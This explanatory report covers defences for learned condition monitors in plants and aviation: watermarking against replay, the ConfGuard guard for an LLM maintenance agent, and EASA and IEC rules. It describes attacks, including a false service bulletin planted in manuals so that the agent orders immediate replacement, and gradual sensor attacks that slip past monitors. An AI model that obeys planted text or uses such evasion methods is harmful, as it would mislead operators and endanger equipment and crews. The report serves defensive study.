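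Physical rules extend the idea to sensors that measure different things. They caught 88% of the altered data in the SWaT experiments until the attacker adjusted the attack to pass them. Jia and colleagues found that 71% of the data the rules caught broke the same rule, which requires two pumps to be off two seconds after a chemical reading drops below 240. Seven of the 23 rules never caught anything. An engineer who counts rules may therefore overestimate the protection, and a fault in one important rule could remove most of it.

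### Marking the control signal to expose replay

Complete replay passes most of these checks, because old readings from a healthy plant agree with one another. Researchers designed physical watermarking for this attack and have studied it since at least 2009. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the monitor checks the plant's response. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes this check as testing whether the response agrees with the system's dynamics. The monitor can detect a replay because the recorded readings contain the response to an old signal.

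For example, suppose a controller moves a valve by an extra +0.5% or −0.5% at random each minute, and the flow changes by the same amount. The flow meter has a random error of 1%, so nobody could see the mark on a graph. The monitor subtracts the flow it would expect without the mark, multiplies the remainder by that minute's mark and averages the results over an hour:

| Readings | Expected average | Standard deviation |
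|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| Replayed | 0 | 0.072 |

An alarm that triggers whenever the average falls below 0.14 would give about one false alarm a day and catch about 97% of replays within the hour.

The drawback of watermarking is that the process never quite settles. Halving the watermark would disturb the plant less, but the monitor would need about four hours to gather the same evidence. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and gives a method that learns the plant's behaviour while it runs, for operators who lack an exact model.

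Other designs try to reduce the loss of control performance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes marks that are applied periodically, so they don't disturb the plant all the time, and marks that are added to the sensor readings and removed before the readings reach the controller. The second kind doesn't reduce control performance, but it cannot expose an attacker who falsifies a reading before the mark is added. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the usual random noise with a randomly delayed copy of the system's estimated state. It suggests this could detect attacks better and disturb the plant less, but the mathematics is much harder.

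An attacker who can read the valve commands and knows how the flow responds can get around watermarking by adding the right response to the old readings. In the example, the attacker would add or subtract 0.5%. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) cites later research on attackers who use learning. The mark is also exposed if malware runs on the device that generates it. The malware at Natanz ran on the controllers themselves, so it could have read any mark they generated.

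Watermarking is a good defence against an intruder who can access the sensors but not the commands. It also requires a command to which the watermark can be added. A system that only measures a bearing's vibration has no such command, unless the operator is willing to vary the machine's speed.

### An agent that orders maintenance

Arunkumar and colleagues developed ConfGuard to protect a maintenance agent, a large language model that receives a predicted remaining life, looks up the procedure in a collection of manuals and issues a work order. The defence combines a physical check with a check on the resulting decision.

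An attacker can reach this agent by altering the sensor window, the stretch of readings from which a neural network predicts the engine's remaining life, or by planting text in the manuals. In the paper's example, a false service bulletin contains an instruction to schedule immediate replacement. The agent can then report the engine's remaining life correctly and still order the wrong work, so checking the reported number would not reveal the attack.

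ConfGuard's sensor check tests whether an engine's predicted remaining life falls as expected. The prediction is capped at 125 cycles. Below that cap, an unrepaired engine loses one cycle of life for every cycle it runs, so its remaining life should never rise and should fall by no more than that. The monitor takes the last 30 predictions it accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and uses the median as the expected value. Predictions near the cap may stay there. If the new prediction is too far above or below the expected value, the monitor sends the case to a human planner and leaves the prediction out of its history.

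With the 30-cycle history, the tolerance is about 20 cycles. If an engine's history implies it has 70 cycles left, a prediction of 5 or 110 goes to a person, while a prediction of 55 passes.

### How ConfGuard sets its tolerance

The tolerance has to allow for ordinary errors in the network's predictions. The usual method, conformal prediction, compares predictions with true values on held-out data and finds a margin that covers a chosen share of the errors. Here, a margin of 27.9 cycles either way covered 90% of them. This coverage is guaranteed only if new data resemble the held-out data, and an attack breaks that condition. ConfGuard therefore uses the margin only to describe normal behaviour and sets its alarms separately.

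Setting the alarms one window at a time produced too many false alarms. A version with a five-window history was meant to send 5% of clean windows to a person but sent 14%. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so their errors are far from independent. A rejected prediction also stays out of the history, which makes the next rejection more likely.

Arunkumar and colleagues fixed this by calibrating on whole engine histories. They run the complete monitor on each of m clean engines and record the share of windows it escalates. They then choose the smallest widening of the tolerance for which

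(sum of the m shares + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 0.05

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible case, a new engine on which every window goes to a person. With 50 engines, the shares can add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1%. With 19, they must all be zero, and with fewer the method cannot meet the target. If the new engine comes from the same kind of fleet, its expected share of false escalations is at most 5%. That limit applies to the average over engines, so a single engine can exceed it, and one in ten of the test engines had more than 7.6% of its windows escalated.

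### The check on the decision

A separate program sets the urgency of the work (maintain now, inspect or do nothing) from the predicted life and its margin of error. If the agent's order has a different urgency, ConfGuard rejects it, allows one retry and then calls a person. With a prediction of 70 cycles and a range from 42 to 98, the correct decision is to inspect, so ConfGuard rejects the order for immediate replacement that came from the false bulletin.

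As published, the rule orders immediate maintenance only if the top of the range is below 25 cycles. The range extends 27.9 cycles above the prediction, so this could happen only if the predicted life were negative. The paper's calculation of how quickly an attacker can cause a false alarm uses the bottom of the range instead, which means ordering maintenance when the prediction falls below about 53 cycles. The software probably works that way too, so anyone who copies the published rule would probably get different behaviour.

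Planted text changed the urgency in 29% of attacked cases without ConfGuard, even when the agent's instructions contained an explicit decision rule, and in none with ConfGuard. Arunkumar and colleagues note that this follows from the design, since the program rejects any urgency but its own. In effect, this takes the decision about urgency away from the language model, which seems sensible because the five models they tested broke a three-line decision rule in 41% to 65% of clean cases on the first attempt.

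The decision check does not protect against false readings and can make them more dangerous, because it derives the "correct" urgency from the corrupted prediction and forces the agent to follow it. Used alone, it raised the success rate of the sensor attack from 54% to 88%, because it stopped the agent from hedging with an inspection, as it had done in about a third of cases without the check. With both checks running, the attack succeeded 12% of the time.

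### How far an attacker can still go

For the main test of the sensor check, the researchers calculated what a hidden attacker could achieve in each of 10,196 windows from 100 simulated engines. The attacker could move the prediction by up to 65 cycles but had to stay within the monitor's tolerance. They compared ConfGuard with a simpler monitor that only checks whether a prediction lies in a plausible fixed range. The table adds a harder set of simulated engines, with six operating conditions and two types of fault, and a real compressor on the Porto metro:

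| Data | Monitor | Healthy windows open to a false alarm | Failing windows open to suppression | Clean windows escalated by ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines | Fixed range | 0.529 | 0.151 | |
| | ConfGuard | 0.046 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Harder simulated engines | Fixed range | 0.221 | 0.808 | |
| | ConfGuard | 0.038 | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| Metro compressor | Fixed range | 0.998 | 0.500 | |
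| | ConfGuard | 0.104 | 0.183 | 0.075 |

The gains are large everywhere, although the compressor data contain only two failures, too few for the calibration guarantee. Suppression is harder to prevent in the compressor data because ConfGuard's tolerance is 2.5 days, longer than the two days' notice the operator wants before maintenance. The table counts suppression only when an attack changes the output for a failing machine to "no action", so it excludes attacks that turn an urgent repair into an inspection.

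More importantly, these figures describe an attacker who strikes once, when the history has not been tampered with. A patient attacker can lower the prediction by a little over 20 cycles at a time. ConfGuard accepts each step and adds it to the history, so the expected value falls too. In four cycles, the attacker can lower a healthy engine's prediction from 125 to below 53. This attacker could trigger a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy windows.

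The paper compares ConfGuard's 0.046 with 0.504 for the Mahalanobis filter and 0.485 for adversarial training. But those two defences keep no history, so an attacker gains nothing by being patient against them, and ConfGuard's 0.638 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Its apparent tenfold advantage therefore applies only to single attacks. The 0.638 doesn't show that ConfGuard is worse, because it is an upper limit for an idealised attacker, while the other two figures come from actual searches that may have missed stronger attacks.

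The patient attacker could also suppress warnings in 22.1% of cases, with or without ConfGuard. The network itself limited the attack, because its predictions of remaining life were much harder to raise than to lower. In the median window, the attacker could lower the prediction by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. Another network might not offer that protection. In experiments by Zhou, Canady and colleagues, lengthening an engine's predicted life was easier than shortening it.

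An outside reference helps somewhat. Updating the expected value only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the false-alarm figure from 0.638 to 0.480. With inspections every 50 cycles, the figure was 0.655, because the old reference no longer tracked the engine well.

### What ConfGuard leaves open

ConfGuard assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the prediction network, the calibration data, the thresholds, the decision rule or the monitor's code, so an operator would have to keep them on a system the attacker can't reach. The paper suggests running the checks in the same part of the plant's network as the historian, where an intruder with access to the historian might be able to change both the readings and the thresholds.

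An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can trip the alarm. In the tests, altered readings sent 96.1% of cases to human planners, and the paper offers no defence against this. Such an attack is easy to notice, but after a week of it the operator may switch the monitor off or approve cases without reading them, which makes an attack that is harder to notice possible.

Planted text can also change parts of the order that the decision check ignores, such as the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date. These attacks succeeded in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Adding a program that tracks where each value came from stopped them, but it sent 24% of the affected cases to a person. The researchers expect errors in these fields to be cheap and recoverable compared with a missed failure. That may hold for a compressor, but the wrong part in an aircraft engine could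 be dangerous.

Repairs are a practical problem for ConfGuard that the paper does not discuss. An overhaul restores an engine's life, which breaks the rule that remaining life never rises. If an engine had 20 predicted cycles left before the work and 125 afterwards, ConfGuard would reject the new prediction and leave it out of the history. The expected value would keep falling, so ConfGuard would reject every later prediction too. An operator would therefore need a way to reset the history after maintenance, but an attacker who could fake a maintenance record could use that reset to make a worn engine look new. The simulated engines run to failure without repairs, so the experiments could not reveal these problems.

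The evidence is also mostly simulated. The planted passages came from templates, and the language models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers did test attackers who knew the thresholds, which many earlier papers did not. They cite a study in which adaptive attacks broke each of eight published defences against planted text more than half the time.

### What can operators do without a learned defence?

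Operators can make the readings harder to alter. The attack that Jia and colleagues describe needs a small computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, between a controller and its sensors. Locked cabinets, sealed connectors and regular wiring checks make such a device harder to install. Where the equipment allows, sensors can sign their readings so that the receiver can detect changes made in transit. Kundu and colleagues note that small battery-powered sensors often lack the power for elaborate security, so a wired sensor may be better for important measurements.

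A hard-wired trip limits the damage when a false reading gets through. For example, a float switch near the top of a tank can cut power to the inlet pump without a network or any software. An attacker who has fooled both the controller and the anomaly detector would still have to go to the tank to defeat the switch. This separation matters because, in the Triton attack, the intruders reached safety controllers over a network. Trips do little against slow wear, because a bearing may run slightly too hot for months without crossing the limit.

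Manual inspection covers that gap if its timing doesn't depend on the monitor. Suppose an engine needs repair when it has 25 cycles left. An inspection every 25 cycles guarantees a check during that period, whatever the model predicts. If operators postpone inspections based on the model's predictions, an attacker who lengthens the predicted life also removes the inspection that would have found the wear. Operators adopt predictive maintenance largely to avoid fixed inspections, so keeping them gives up part of the saving. They could keep the fixed schedule only for visible faults that would be dangerous to miss.

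## What do aviation rules require?

European rules require aircraft makers, airlines and maintenance organisations to manage security risks that could affect safety, but they don't set out how to test a learned monitor against an attacker. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for such tests in non-binding guidance, which it has started to turn into formal specifications.

### Severity sets the amount of evidence

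Aviation authorities decide how much evidence they need by asking what would happen if a function failed. For large aeroplanes, the scale is roughly:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | Once in 10 million flight hours | B |
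| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| None | No limit | E |

Engineers can estimate how often a piece of hardware fails at random, but they don't calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, they follow a development process that becomes stricter as the level rises, on the assumption that a recognised process leaves few enough errors for that level. EASA describes this approach in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, 2024).

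Trained networks don't fit that process well. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives two reasons from his work at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Testers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, but a few inputs can run all of a neural network's code without revealing much about its behaviour. They also trace each piece of code to a requirement, which is pointless for a network because nobody chose its individual weights to meet requirements.

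The severity of a health monitor's failure depends on what people stop doing because they have the monitor. Suppose mechanics inspect a helicopter gearbox bearing every 100 hours, and a failed bearing could bring the helicopter down. If the monitor only advises them, they still inspect the bearing after a false "healthy" reading, and the helicopter is about as safe as it was without the monitor.

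The operator may instead want maintenance credit, which is approval to let the monitor change the required maintenance, for example by replacing that inspection. A false "healthy" reading could then lead directly to a crash, so the monitor would need an assurance level that matches that severity, unless another independent check remained.

Under EASA's guidance, a learned monitor could not yet reach that level. EASA says it will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, because it has little experience with the technology and lacks ways to show compliance with some of the harder objectives. It restricts unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabeled data, to level D. That restriction would probably apply to many of the anomaly detectors plants use.

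EASA also grades a system by how much it does for the user. A network that predicts remaining life would be Level 1A, a program that helps an engineer choose between repairs would be Level 1B, and one that acts automatically while a person can override each action would be Level 2A. This grade is separate from severity, so a Level 1A prediction can still be critical to safety if people rely on it.

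These arrangements are less developed for software on the ground, where airlines run many of their engine models. EASA notes that aircraft maintenance has no specific guidance on initial safety assessment, and it plans to develop a risk assessment for AI in that field. Current maintenance rules divide the work into tasks, and a person signs off each one. EASA expects no change to those rules for systems that only assist people. But sign-off covers only scheduled work, so it would not catch a missed inspection if an attacker suppressed the warning that would have prompted it.

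### The security rules already in force

In 2020, EASA added information security to its certification specifications for large aircraft and helicopters. An applicant must identify how unauthorised electronic access could endanger the aircraft, then reduce the risk to an acceptable level and verify that the protection works. EASA expects the verification to combine analysis, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing".

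The usual method comes from two technically equivalent industry standards, ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. EASA recognises them in its AMC 20-42 guidance, which it also applies to airborne systems that use machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has traditionally set security conditions separately for each new aircraft design, but proposed a general rule in August 2024.

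For the engine attacks described earlier, an applicant would start with how an attacker could reach the data. Someone might attach a device to the aircraft's data bus, so the applicant could restrict access to the connectors or authenticate the messages, and then test those measures. This work could prevent the attack without anyone examining the network that predicts engine life, but it would not show what happens to the prediction if an attacker gets through.

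Part-IS, a pair of European regulations, covers organisations rather than aircraft designs. Each organisation must run a management system for information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The rules have applied to designers and manufacturers since 16 October 2025 and to airlines and maintenance organisations since 22 February 2026. *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes the requirements as binding.

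Part-IS is therefore the binding rule that applies most directly to an airline's ground-based prognostic model. EASA gives poisoning during development as an example of what organisations will have to manage under it. However, an organisation could meet that duty by controlling who can edit its maintenance data, without testing how a model behaves when trained on poisoned data. The rule would probably affect an analytics company with no aviation approval of its own only through its contracts with airlines.

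### What EASA asks about manipulated data

EASA's concept paper goes further than the security rules by covering the model itself. Its main idea is learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give confidence that a model has learned its task properly. The applicant sets requirements for the data, trains the model, verifies it, converts it into the software that will run in service, and verifies it again.

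The applicant must also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. For a bearing monitor, this might cover shaft speeds of 8,000 to 12,000 revolutions per minute and temperatures of 20 to 90 °C. The training and test data have to cover that domain, and the system has to recognise inputs from outside it. Checking ranges is fairly easy for a few sensors, but EASA acknowledges that it becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. An attacker can also keep every reading inside its range and change only the combination of readings.

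Seven of the paper's objectives bear most directly on manipulation:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Examples EASA gives |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse how stable the training process is | Replaced data points, added noise, wrong labels |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable throughout its domain | Sensor noise, edge cases |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Edge cases, inputs unlike the training data, "adversarial" cases |
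| IMP-10 | Verify robustness again in the final software | Edge cases and inputs unlike the training data |
| IS-01 | Identify security risks that affect safety | Evasion, poisoning, and probing a model to learn how it behaves |
| IS-02 | Document how to reduce those risks | Protections specific to machine learning |
| IS-03 | Verify that the protections work | A backdoor check for poisoning, adversarial cases for evasion |

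EASA asks for both a risk assessment and tests. It describes evasion much as the research does, as "small perturbations leading to large modification of its outputs". EASA suggests that applicants use optimisation tools to search for inputs that cause this, as an attacker would, and retrain the model on the ones they find.

The tests are loosely defined. EASA describes adversarial cases as ones that don't follow from the requirements but may affect the model's expected behaviour. It doesn't specify how large the changes should be, what the attacker is assumed to know or what counts as a pass. One applicant might try a few awkward inputs while another attacks the model with full knowledge of its weights and defences, and both could say they had addressed the objective. EASA's examples for the final software also leave out adversarial cases, although a separate objective requires the applicant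 to show that converting the model has not harmed its properties.

EASA's suggestion against poisoning is weaker. It names STRIP, a technique developed to find backdoors in image classifiers. The tester blends a suspicious input with several ordinary ones. The classifier's answers normally vary across the blends, but they may stay the same if the input contains a trigger. STRIP therefore requires an input that contains the trigger, which a tester is unlikely to have before the model enters service. It would also need to be adapted for a network that outputs a number of cycles instead of a class.

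EASA says that no commonly recognised protection works in all cases, and that protections for machine-learning systems may weaken faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to assume that unforeseen attacks will occur and to make systems fail safely. For a life predictor, that could mean returning to scheduled inspections whenever its data look doubtful.

Two of EASA's more ordinary safety objectives would also help. EASA asks applicants to record data from service and protect its integrity, which would give investigators some of the evidence that many industrial plants lack. It also warns that duplicating a function improves reliability only if the copies make uncorrelated errors. An operator running three networks trained on the same engines would have trouble showing this, because attacks computed on one network often work on another.

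### From guidance to rules

EASA says the concept paper is not definitive guidance. But EASA could apply parts of it to a particular aircraft by writing special conditions for that certification project, so applicants can't simply ignore it.

In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems with supervised or unsupervised learning, and that EASA opened it to comments for three months. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

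The proposal creates a general framework but does not yet connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to do that through a second proposal in 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the requirements will depend on how much authority a system has and how severely its failure could affect safety.

The second step matters more for health monitoring. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists Part-IS and the continuing airworthiness regulations among the rules EASA intends to amend, so requirements specific to AI could eventually apply to a model run in an airline's maintenance office. Prognostics may not be an early priority, though. The November 2025 overview of aviation projects in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual inspection and troubleshooting under aircraft maintenance, but not life prediction.

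Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, describes it as still in development. An early outline by Cofer follows much the same steps as EASA's learning assurance. It has developers look for unintended behaviour by testing inputs that fall between the training examples, making small changes to those examples, and trying inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

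Cofer connects adversarial inputs with stability, the model's response to small changes. EASA's paper instead lists them under robustness in adverse conditions, and describes stability mainly in terms of disturbances such as sensor noise. A company that tested stability with random noise and robustness with extreme weather could therefore miss the small, deliberate changes that caused most of the errors in the engine experiments.

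The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a step-by-step approach that starts with less risky uses to gain experience. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. This matters for poisoning because an attacker can keep influencing a monitor that retrains on its own readings.

The documents have different legal force:

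| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's aircraft security specifications | Added in 2020 | Yes, once they form part of an aircraft's certification requirements |
| AMC 20-42, with ED-202A and DO-326A | In use | No, an applicant may propose another method |
| Part-IS | Applied in stages from October 2025 to February 2026 | Yes |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | No, unless EASA applies parts of it to a project |
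| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | No, as a proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In development in 2026 | No |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No |

### Testing a bearing predictor with mathematics

EASA considers formal methods a promising way to verify robustness. These methods use mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, which a finite number of tests can't do. EASA and Collins Aerospace tried them on a real type of monitor in the ForMuLA project, which they completed in April 2023.

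The monitor predicts the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, and mechanics use its output for maintenance on the ground. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes the verification in more detail. The monitor is a convolutional network, and Collins engineers supplied bearing degradation data to train and test it.

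The researchers translated several requirements into mathematical properties. Stability means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in predicted life. Monotonicity means that the output moves in a consistent direction, so predicted life should not rise as signs of damage grow. A monotonic network would make suppression harder to disguise, because an attacker could lengthen the predicted life only by making the bearing look healthier.

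A requirement such as stability should hold for every possible input, but proving that for a large network is usually impractical. Kirov and colleagues instead proved properties for small regions around the examples in their test data. They used abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the network's output, and falsification, which runs the network on many inputs to look for a violation. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable.

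EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the project as concrete evidence that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA does not claim that the project proved the predictor safe for all inputs, and it says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. It intended the results to feed into MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that it launched in 2022 with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. EASA expects MLEAP's findings to support its work on the new rules.

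Collins also made the problem public so that others could improve the tools. Kirov and Rollini published trained networks, test data and example properties in *Benchmark* (2024). The task appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and was still included in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It has three networks of different sizes, and competitors have to test stability and monotonicity and show that the predicted life falls within an expected range when the inputs fall within given ranges.

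*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) mentions a more demanding use of the predictor, informing pilots about component health during flight. An error could then affect their decisions, so the same network might need a higher assurance level than it does for use on the ground.

### How a verifier limits a prediction

A verifier needs a set of permitted inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the test in a form that, for a single output, becomes:

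g(z) = max(f(z) − u, l − f(z))

Here z is any permitted set of readings, f(z) is the network's prediction, and l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable predictions. The property holds if g(z) is zero or less for every permitted z. There are infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to find the largest value of g without trying them all.

A tiny example network takes two readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two internal units, h₁ and h₂. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero, as units in many modern networks do. Both readings are 0.5, so the network predicts 50 cycles of life. An attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1, and the prediction must stay within 15 cycles of the original, between 35 and 65.

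The verifier first calculates the lowest and highest value at each step:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Predicted life = 100 − 50h₁ + 50h₂ | 40 | 70 |

The upper limit of 70 exceeds 65, but this doesn't mean an attack exists. Reaching 70 would require h₁ to be 0.8, which requires both readings to be 0.4, and h₂ to be 0.2, which requires x₁ to be 0.6. The calculation allowed this impossible combination because it treated the two units as independent.

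The verifier can remove that error by splitting the problem into two cases at the point where h₂ changes its behaviour. If x₁ is greater than x₂, the formula simplifies to 100 − 100x₂, which is at most 60. Otherwise, h₂ is zero and the formula becomes 100 − 50x₁ − 50x₂, which is also at most 60. The prediction therefore always lies between 40 and 60, which proves the property.

If the requirement had been to stay within 8 cycles, the same calculation would have found an attack. Lowering both readings to 0.4 raises the prediction to 60, two cycles above the limit. A verifier can therefore return a proof or a harmful input that engineers can use as a test case, but it may also run out of time and return neither.

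Time is the main problem because each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases to check. Thirty such units could produce more than a billion cases. Good verifiers discard most of them early, but the number still tends to grow with the size of the network. It also grows with the size of the permitted changes, because wider input ranges leave more units undecided. Engineers can therefore prove more about small networks and small attacks than about large ones.

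### What such a proof leaves out

A local proof covers only readings close to the example the engineers chose. Suppose each reading ranges from 0 to 1 and the proof allows a change of 0.05 in either direction. The proof then covers a tenth of the range for one reading, but only one part in 10²⁰ of the possible combinations for 20 readings. Most combinations would never occur in a working machine, so the gap is smaller in practice, but no realistic set of examples would close it.

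Proofs of stability around many examples can still support a useful estimate. If engineers choose 1,000 windows of bearing data at random and prove stability for 950, they can expect about 95% of new windows to be stable too, provided the new windows resemble the old ones. Kirov and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: testing how well local properties represent the whole domain and calculating limits on the error.

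A stability proof also covers only input changes up to a set size, such as 5%. An attacker who can replace a sensor's readings completely need not stay within that limit. If the attacker replays earlier healthy readings, even a perfectly stable network could classify a failing bearing as healthy.

Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A network that always predicted 60 cycles would pass any stability test but be useless. If poisoned data have taught a network to treat a worn bearing as new, a verifier may prove that it makes this mistake consistently. However, a stability proof does apply to backdoor triggers that fall within the permitted changes, even ones the engineers don't know about, because the verifier analyses the finished network and considers every permitted change.

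Engineers also have to choose acceptable outputs to suit the maintenance decision. If a bearing has 20 cycles left and the permitted error is 15, a network that reports 35 passes. But if the operator repairs bearings when 25 cycles remain, that error would delay the repair.

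## What do the rules for energy and industry require?

Energy and industrial rules require operators to deal with equipment failures and intruders, but few mention learned monitors. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which from December 2027 will require suppliers of some monitors to protect them against evasion and poisoning. Most other documents that discuss such attacks are advice or voluntary standards, which become compulsory only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

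### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. Both concern safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong, for example by closing a tank's inlet valve when the level gets too high.

The standards distinguish random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a design error. As in aviation, engineers estimate how often hardware fails at random and rely on a strict development process to prevent design errors.

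Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, the levels are:

| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose faults in the control system would overfill the tank once every 10 years. A trip that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once in 1,000 years, provided the control fault doesn't also disable the trip. An intruder could disable the trip and then overfill the tank, and the 1,000-year figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

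Both standards acknowledge this problem but leave the details to security standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends a security threat analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

Most learned monitors are not safety functions, so these standards mainly limit how far a plant can rely on them. Under IEC 61511, a protective measure in the ordinary control system, such as an alarm that an operator has to answer, can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If the tank had only such an alarm, the plant could claim one overflow in 100 years at best. A learned monitor outside the safety system would probably also count for no more than a tenfold reduction.

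The standards give little help with putting a learned model inside the safety system. According to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international report TR 5469, mature safety standards don't cover AI and some forbid it. IEC 61508 does list AI as a way to correct software faults, but advises against it at the three highest safety integrity levels. The committees are reviewing that entry for a future edition.

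### Industrial security standards

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, starts from the attacker. The operator divides the plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target level that depends on the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
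| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The intruders who locked water utilities out of their controllers would probably fit level 2, and Stuxnet's developers level 4. The levels don't specify what the attacker knows about a trained model.

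IEC 62443 requires measures such as authenticating users, protecting messages against tampering and checking inputs. An input check could reject a reading of 900 °C from a thermometer that can only read up to 300 °C, but it would accept a false reading of 72 °C, because the format and value are plausible.

According to TR 5469, IEC 62443 and similar standards apply to AI systems in the same way as to other software when malicious inputs make the software malfunction, for example by overflowing its memory. TR 5469 considers existing standards for non-AI systems insufficient against inputs that make a model calculate the wrong answer while the software runs correctly.

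### Using AI in or near a safety system

TR 5469 is advice. ISO and IEC published it in January 2024 as a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), to help developers use AI in safety systems. It includes an example of a scheme that grades each use of AI by its connection to the safety system. The monitoring examples in this table are illustrations:

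| Usage level | Role of the AI | Monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network that shuts down a compressor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A network that diagnoses faults in the trip's own sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers choose the trip's settings |
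| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A detector that warns of a sticking valve |
| D | Isolated from the safety function | A model that forecasts energy costs from copied data |

Many plant monitors would fall under level C. A detector that catches a sticking valve early reduces how often the trip has to act, so an attacker who suppresses the warning makes the plant rely on the trip more often.

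The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to cover what those standards miss. For Class III, no known method could reduce the risk enough when the report appeared. One product can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network could be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

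Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service. At the other levels, all learning must happen during development. A detector that retrains itself on live readings therefore wouldn't fit the scheme unless the operator isolated it from the safety function. The operator could presumably retrain it offline instead and approve each version before use, which would also allow time to check for poisoned data.

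TR 5469 explains that evasion attacks can hide small, optimised changes in numerical data as well as in images, and that such changes often work on several models. It advises developers to assess how an attack would affect safety before deciding how much protection to add, because the risk depends heavily on the sensors and processing around the model. It sometimes allows them to omit protection if an attack could harm only the possible attackers. This exception would rarely apply in a plant, where an intruder could injure the crew.

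The suggested defences include adversarial training, using several different models, and a conventional safety function that takes over when the AI becomes unsafe. The report cites cases in which published defences failed. It also recommends testing input-transformation defences against an attack designed to get past them.

Another suggestion, suited to slow industrial processes, is for developers to filter out changes faster than the physical system could produce. The temperature of a large tank of water can't rise and fall by a degree every second, so a filter could remove such a false ripple, but a false drift of one degree a day would get through. Filtering could also delay a genuine alarm, and the report warns that the properties that help a system resist attacks can conflict with those that keep it safe.

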